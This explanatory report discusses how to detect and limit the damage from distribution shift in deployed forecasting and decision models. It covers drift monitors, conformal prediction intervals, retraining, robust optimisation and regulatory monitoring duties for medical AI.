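By 2026 the Meteorological Department also had an AI system that forecasts the monsoon for individual blocks. In a separate forecast, the department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived nine days later, on 4 June. That error isn't evidence against the block-level system, because the Kerala forecast was made separately and predicted a different event.

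Parija (2026), in *India urges crop shift for monsoon planting as rains falter*, reports that rainfall from 1 to 24 June was 42% below normal. The government urged farmers in rain-fed areas with little irrigation to switch to crops that need less water, such as pulses, oilseeds and millets. It gave them an instruction rather than a probability, but it did at least address the farmers with most to lose from a dry season.

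There appears to be no public check yet of the block-level forecasts against the rain that followed. The dry June doesn't show that they were wrong, because a good forecast could have given a late onset a high probability, and total rainfall is a different measure from the date when continuous rain begins. Outsiders can judge the forecasts only with the probabilities the department issued at the time. Aitken and colleagues publicly archived their 2025 forecasts as they produced them and planned to do the same in 2026, so researchers should at least be able to test the blend on a second unusual season.

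## How can a system notice a shift and limit the damage?

Researchers can wait until the season ends to judge a monsoon forecast, but people acting on a model's forecasts need to know sooner if those forecasts have got worse. They can monitor the model's inputs, its forecast errors, or the quality of the decisions that follow. They can also choose plans that do less harm if a shift goes unnoticed.

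### Inputs, errors or decisions?

A system can detect a shift earliest by monitoring its inputs. If a hospital starts admitting many more patients over 80, its software can detect the change the same day, before anyone knows how those patients fare. But many changes in the inputs are harmless, and a concept shift can make forecasts fail even when the inputs look normal.

Forecast errors are better evidence, but outcomes often arrive late. A shop knows its milk sales the same day, while a lender may wait years to see who repays. A larger error also doesn't always matter, because the best decision may stay the same. A planner most needs to know whether another decision would now be much better, and that takes more information than the forecast error.

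| What to monitor | When the evidence arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Before the forecast | Many changes are harmless, and some harmful shifts leave no trace |
| Errors | After the outcome | The outcome may take months, and the error may not affect the decision |
| Decisions | After enough data on current conditions | Someone has to specify what each decision costs |

The US Veterans Health Administration scores patients on their chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scoring formula to more than five million veterans a year. Of the tenth with the highest scores in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days. For the 2020 scores, the share was 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. The study found no significant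 decline between 2016 and 2018.

Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly by 2020, including office visits, hospital admissions and blood test results, and most of those shifts came with the pandemic. An input monitor would have raised many alarms, but refitting the formula without the shifted inputs did not reduce the decline.

A simpler cause accounts for nearly all of it. The share of veterans who had one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score continued to flag a tenth of veterans, however healthy the group was. It caught about 48% of cases in both years, so at the lower rate about 14% of its flags were correct. Someone responding to the input alarms could have spent months repairing the wrong part of the model.

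*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends monitoring other measures alongside overall accuracy, including missing data, the rate of alerts, calibration and how often staff override the model.

### Telling a shift from noise

Forecast errors vary from day to day even when nothing has changed. A common way to pick out a lasting change is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Let e(t) be today's error divided by the usual standard deviation. The monitor calculates

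S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds, say, 4. While errors average zero, S keeps dropping back towards zero. If demand rises by one standard deviation, S climbs by about half a point a day, and the alarm comes after about eight days. With independent, normally distributed errors, this monitor raises a false alarm about once in 11 months. A lower threshold would catch the shift sooner but give more false alarms.

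Real forecast errors often come in runs, which makes false alarms more common. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) measured this in simulations that tested whether forecast ranges contained the stated share of outcomes. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 16% of the time for one type of volatile series and 32% for another, because it treated each day as independent.

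Developers can set the thresholds for shift alarms by simulation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does this for language models that choose between options. It tracks how uncertain the model is, how far each input is from a set of familiar inputs, and how the mix of predicted answers changes across 50 cases. Its thresholds allow a false alarm in at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift. The real false alarm rate will be similar only if the simulated streams resemble the real ones.

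After an alarm, the operator still has to decide whether to act. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) criticizes existing monitoring methods for not weighing the benefit of intervening against the drawbacks.

### Is the current decision still good enough?

*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test called RADAR for decisions that are hard to change, such as police district boundaries. If calls to the police double everywhere, the data shift a great deal, but the same boundaries may still divide the work equally. If calls move from one side of the city to the other, the boundaries may need to change.

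Let z₀ be the current decision, X the conditions, θ the planner's priorities and f the resulting cost. The test estimates

Δ = E_now[f(z₀; X, θ)] − min over z of E_now[f(z; X, θ)],

which is the expected regret from keeping the old decision. It raises an alarm if Δ is significantly above a tolerance τ. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the priorities from the old decision. A cake shop that orders the 60% quantile of demand, for example, must treat a missed sale as 1.5 times as bad as a leftover cake.
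2. Split the recent data in half at random, and use one half to find the best new decision.
3. Compare the old and new decisions on the other half.

The split guards against the optimiser's curse, since a new decision will look too good on the data used to choose it. Suppose that on 100 days in the second half, a new order would have earned the shop an average of 20 more a day, with a standard deviation of 60. The standard error is 60/√100 = 6. With a tolerance of 5, the test statistic is (20 − 5)/6 = 2.5. This exceeds 1.64, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, so the shop should change its order.

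Zheng and colleagues tried the method on a simulated shop that divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, using pictures of products to represent demand. A harmless shift changed which clothes appeared in the pictures but not the share of each group. A harmful shift changed the shares so that a different division of the shelves became better, although the cost of the old division barely changed. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 trials with a strong shift.

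| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Change in the average input | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the inputs | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the cost of the old decision | 6% | 4% |

RADAR missed the harmful shift about a third of the time. The general input test caught it about as often as RADAR did, but also raised an alarm in every trial with the harmless shift. Monitoring the old decision's cost missed the harmful shift because that cost hadn't changed much. Zheng and colleagues designed the shift to expose this weakness, and another harmful shift in their study was detectable from both the inputs and the cost.

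RADAR was also applied to records from Atlanta, where the police used the same six zones from December 2011 to March 2019. Its first alarm came in June 2016, almost three years before the police changed the zones. A standard change detector was above its threshold at every check, so it gave no indication of when to act. The new zones cut workload imbalance by 43% and response times for urgent calls by 5.8%.

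This is encouraging, but the researchers ran the test after the fact and chose the tolerance themselves. The improvement in 2019 shows that a better plan existed by then, but it doesn't show that switching in 2016 would have been worthwhile. If redrawing the zones costs $1 million and the new ones last five years, redrawing is worthwhile only if the old ones cost at least $200,000 a year more than the best alternative. Zheng and colleagues leave matching the tolerance to such costs for future work.

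The method assumes that the old decision was optimal when the planner made it and that the cost formula is right. If the old decision is consistent with several sets of priorities, the answer may depend on which set is correct, and more data on current conditions won't show which one is. A test that raises no alarm doesn't prove that the decision is still good. The police test used actual response times and workloads, so a decision monitor may have to wait for outcomes, just as an error monitor does.

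### Building an interval from past errors

A planner can also allow for forecast errors without knowing what will cause them. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its *coverage* is how often it does. *Conformal prediction* builds such intervals from the past errors of any forecasting model. Take a supermarket with 99 days of milk sales that it didn't use to train its model:

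1. It records the size of the forecast error on each day.
2. It sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 80 litres.
3. If the next forecast is 900 litres, the interval runs from 820 to 980.

The guarantee requires the new day to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days was equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of being the smallest, the largest or anything in between, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90/100. For n past errors and a target miss rate a, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the coverage as

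⌈n(1 − a)⌉/(n + 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The result holds even for a bad model, though the interval will be wide.

A shift breaks the assumption. If a rival shop closes and demand rises by 60 litres, an interval of plus or minus 80 litres contains the outcome only about 66% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. Under covariate shift, giving more weight to relevant past errors can restore the coverage if the weights are accurate.

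Even without a shift, 90% coverage is an average over all kinds of days. If a fifth of all days are holidays, the intervals could contain the outcome on 95% of ordinary days but only 70% of holidays. A manager who mainly worries about holidays would need to check their coverage separately.

### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès developed *adaptive conformal inference* for data that shift. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit. Let a be the target miss rate, a(t) the miss rate used to set the interval at time t, and err(t) equal to 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The rule is

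a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t)),

where g sets the size of the steps. With a = 0.1, g = 0.05 and a(t) = 0.1, a miss lowers the level to 0.055, so the next interval uses the 94.5% quantile of past errors instead of the 90% quantile. A hit raises the level to 0.105, and the next interval is slightly narrower. One miss moves the level as far as nine hits do, so it stays steady only if about one forecast in ten misses.

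This gives a guarantee for any data, including data that shift in the worst possible way. Adding up the rule over T forecasts gives

a(T+1) − a(1) = g × [aT − number of misses].

The level can't wander far. Below zero, the interval includes every possible value, so the next outcome must be a hit, which pushes the level back up. Above one, the interval is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. If the level starts at 0.1, the overall miss rate is therefore within

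(0.9 + g)/(gT)

of the target. For g = 0.05 and 1,000 forecasts, that is 1.9 percentage points.

### How an average can hide a crisis

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the original because it concerns only the average coverage over the whole stream of forecasts. For example, a forecaster has exactly 90% coverage if the range given includes every possible outcome on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth.

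The real method can also fail when it matters most. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, 20 misses in a row lower the level only from 0.1 to 0.01, so the intervals could miss on all 20 days of a financial crash. If they also miss on 80 of the other 980 days, the miss rate over all 1,000 days is still exactly 10%.

Larger steps react faster but soon produce useless intervals. With g = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next eight intervals include every possible value. They count as hits, but they don't help a planner decide how much to order.

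Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. The version with a fixed level clearly failed for some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage over any two years stayed near 90%, varying about as much as it would by chance. But ten misses in a row would lower a two-year average by less than two points, so this average is a poor measure of coverage in the worst weeks. Coverage was also much less stable when they used the raw error instead of dividing it by the predicted volatility.

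In their other test, they predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. Coverage with a fixed level fell sharply as the results moved from one time zone to the next, but the adaptive intervals kept it near 90%.

Late outcomes slow the correction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that for forecasts made five steps ahead, the rule splits into five separate sequences, and each outcome corrects only every fifth interval. With g = 0.05, a sudden shift could cause 15 misses before all five sequences have infinitely wide intervals, compared with three misses when outcomes arrive immediately. In the paper's simulations, the effect of the delay depended partly on how long patterns in the errors lasted.

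The basic rule also makes the same correction after a miss of one litre as after a miss of 500. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) proposes a version that makes larger corrections after larger misses.

Ordinary conformal prediction is often good enough when conditions are stable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared it with several adaptive methods on simulated data, with a coverage target of 90%. On three kinds of stable series, all of these methods came very close to the target. After a sudden change in the mean, coverage fell to about 84% with ordinary conformal prediction but stayed near 90% with adaptive conformal inference.

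Adaptation can do harm even when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, point out that the number of times a perfect 90% interval misses still varies by chance. Over 10,000 independent days, it would miss about 1,000 times, give or take 30. Adaptive conformal inference with g = 0.05 has to stay within 19 of 1,000, so after a lucky run it narrows intervals that were already right. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid this harm, up to constant factors, if the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as √T. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the number of misses would otherwise exceed the permitted deviation.

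### When to retrain

To improve the forecast itself rather than widen its intervals, developers can *recalibrate* the model, which means adjusting its output, or retrain it on newer data. Recalibration may involve only one or two numbers, such as the recent average error or a new base rate, so it needs little data. A weekly correction of this kind would have removed most of the error in Google's flu estimates for 2012/13. But if a new treatment has made some high-risk patients safer than others, raising or lowering everyone's score won't correct the patients' ranking, so the developers need to retrain the model.

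Recent data are more relevant after a shift, but there are fewer of them. Imagine that the cake shop's long-run average demand is 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the manager suspects that it has changed. The average of the last n days has a typical error of 20/√n, while the old average is wrong by the size of the shift, d. The new average is more accurate only if

n > (20/d)².

Detecting a shift of 10 cakes takes more than 4 days of data, a shift of 5 takes more than 16, and a shift of 2 takes more than 100. A shop that retrains after every unusual week will mostly be fitting its model to noise.

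Recent data may also be incomplete. Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers eventually default, but only a tenth of those defaults happen in the first three months. After three months, the newest loans will show a default rate of only 1%, and a model trained on them would greatly underestimate the risk of lending. Recent outcomes may also reflect the model's influence, as in the hospital that kept starting and stopping treatment.

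Frequent retraining seems to bring little benefit for ordinary retail forecasts. Researchers have studied this with *global models*, which learn from many products' sales at once. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compared ten of these models under continuous, periodic and no retraining. According to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), global models often stay accurate when developers retrain them less often, and their forecasts can become more stable. It cites savings of up to 75% in computing costs. These results are for whole datasets, so an extra round of retraining may still help after a sudden break.

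A retrained model also needs a new check before use. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing performance whenever developers retrain a model or change a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 may flag many more patients with the new model than with the old one.

### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

*Distributionally robust optimisation* takes possible errors into account when choosing the plan. It considers every distribution close to the estimated one and picks the action whose worst expected cost is lowest:

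x* = the x that minimises [max over Q with d(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q[c(x, ξ)]].

Here P̂ is the estimated distribution, Q is an alternative, d measures the distance between them, and the *radius* ρ is the largest distance allowed. This serves a similar purpose to the uncertainty penalty for agents in an earlier section.

A hypothetical hospital estimates a 10% chance of a bad flu winter and has three staffing plans. The radius is how far the true chance could be from 10%. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

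| Plan | Ordinary winter | Bad winter | Expected cost, 10% chance | Expected cost, 20% chance | Expected cost, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra nurses | 10 | 60 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Some nurses on call | 16 | 30 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 23 |
| A full extra team | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

With a radius of zero, the hospital hires nobody. With a radius of 10 percentage points, it plans for a 20% chance and puts some nurses on call, which costs 2.4 more on average if the original estimate was right. With a radius of 40 points, it hires the full team and pays 7 more.

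The guarantee fails if the shift is larger than the radius. With a radius of 10 points, the hospital calculates an expected cost of at most 18.8, but if the true chance is 50%, the expected cost is 23. The plan is still better than having no extra nurses, but it is no longer the best one. A larger radius wouldn't help against something missing from the table, such as a strike that keeps the on-call nurses at home.

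Most methods for choosing the radius don't address distribution shift. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) explains that researchers typically choose a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with high probability. But "true" here means the distribution that generated the past data. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026), the radius can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. A shop with four times as much sales history would therefore use about half the radius, even though the extra data may be of little help in predicting next year's sales.

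*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead bases the radius on a high quantile of forecast errors under similar conditions. This radius is more relevant to planning, but like a conformal interval, it will be too small if errors suddenly grow.

### Does robust planning work?

In theory, increasing the radius moves the planner smoothly from average-case to worst-case planning. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows these two extremes for the performance of algorithms, where a radius near zero reproduces the average case in the data and a large enough radius gives the worst case. Tests on decisions have had mixed results on how large the radius should be.

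In the simulations of *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025), robust methods at first improved on ordinary planning as the radius grew, but several then became too cautious and performed worse. Nobody can calculate the best radius in practice because that requires knowing the true distribution, but testing on held-out data can give an estimate. If those data come from before a shift, the estimate may be wrong.

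Robustness can also fail to protect against bad cases. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) tested an older, related method that guards against a set of possible outcomes rather than a set of distributions. On 25 problems of choosing among 50 items, very small sets worked best. Once the radius of the set passed 0.168, both the average and worst results deteriorated. A planner who guards against implausible outcomes may choose badly for the ones that occur. One set contained none of the test outcomes, so its formal guarantee applied to none of them.

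By contrast, *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) recommends making the radius as large as possible. In 20 runs, plans made with a radius of at least 0.3 met a requirement on new data more than 90% of the time on average. But that figure doesn't measure how much the planner gave up to meet the requirement.

Ordinary planning sometimes does as well as robust planning, or better. For one of the robust investment strategies in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025), every increase in the radius made the results worse. For the other, moderate radii changed the results little and large ones made them worse.

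The robust plan may also be identical to the ordinary one. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies a buyer for whom a shortage costs 20 times as much as buying a unit in advance. In the simplest version, its solver keeps the ordinary plan unless that plan's expected cost plus 20ρ, where ρ is the radius, exceeds the cost of buying the maximum. If the maximum costs 1 and the ordinary plan has an expected cost of 0.6, the buyer keeps the ordinary plan up to a radius of 0.02 and buys the maximum beyond that.

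### Simpler ways to limit the harm

A reserve protects against an error whatever its cause. The electric van in an earlier section got stranded on a 100-kilometre route after its software predicted a range of 102. If the firm had planned to use only 85% of the predicted range, it would have allowed at most 87 kilometres and chosen another route. The reserve also shortens routes on days when the prediction is right, and it still fails if the true range is less than 85% of the predicted one.

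Planners can also take steps they can stop or reverse. A company that resells its first 1,000 houses before buying more would lose $20 million if its forecasts were $20,000 too high per house. The same error on the houses Zillow bought in one quarter would cost about ten times as much. But waiting means missing profitable purchases when the forecasts are right, and it works only if the early results arrive before the next big commitment.

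A second forecast is most useful when it comes from a different method. If two forecasts each have errors with a standard deviation of 20, and the errors have a correlation of r, their average has a standard deviation of

20 × √[(1 + r)/2].

If two forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 20, averaging them reduces it to 14.1 when the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two models trained on the same data, it only falls to 19.5. A crude second forecast can also help people notice when the first is wrong. For example, people could have used the CDC's weekly figures to see that Google's flu estimates were too high in the winter of 2012/13.

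Software can also hand unfamiliar cases to a person. Suppose a model gets 90% of 900 familiar cases and 60% of 100 unfamiliar ones right, for a total of 870 correct answers. If a person takes over all the unfamiliar cases and gets 75% of them right, the total rises to 885. But the software has to recognise those cases. If it hands over only half of them, along with 45 familiar cases of which the person gets 80% right, the total is 873.

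In the experiments described earlier, people were often no better than the model on unfamiliar cases, so handing those cases to people may not help. A large shift can also produce more unfamiliar cases than people can handle. If the share of unfamiliar cases rises from 10% to 50%, staff have five times as many to review, possibly during an emergency.

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules", which specify in advance when to take a model out of use. A hospital could decide, for instance, to review its sepsis alerts whenever they flag more than 15% of patients for three days. Staff would then not have to argue about the threshold during a surge in alerts.

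### What must medical companies monitor?

Monitoring of medical AI is still patchy. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions use AI without a lasting way to monitor it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists many proposed methods for monitoring AI on medical images but few recent reports of monitoring in routine operation. Interviewees in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported models that worked for one patient group and failed for another.

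In the United States, makers of AI-enabled medical devices must follow the same general quality rules as other device makers. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes an industry comment that these rules include monitoring feedback, handling complaints, dealing with faulty products and making improvements based on surveillance after sale. The rules are binding, but they don't prescribe a particular test for distribution shift.

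The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers more specific but nonbinding advice. Its draft guidance says that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). In a separate request for public comment, the FDA acknowledges that tests on past data can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, but the paper sets no current requirements (National Law Review, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

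The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73). However, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties. According to a European Parliament summary, the high-risk obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same 2028 date.

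Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, instead lists the monitoring and reporting duties for systems in regulated products as applying since 2 August 2026. Its entry covers only the two articles on monitoring and reporting, while the other accounts describe high-risk duties in general, so it is unclear when the duties start for medical devices. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission will be able to limit the Act's requirements where medical device laws already contain similar ones.

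Even a manufacturer under a strict duty depends on the hospitals that use its software. It can count alerts, but it usually needs a hospital's records to find out which patients became ill.
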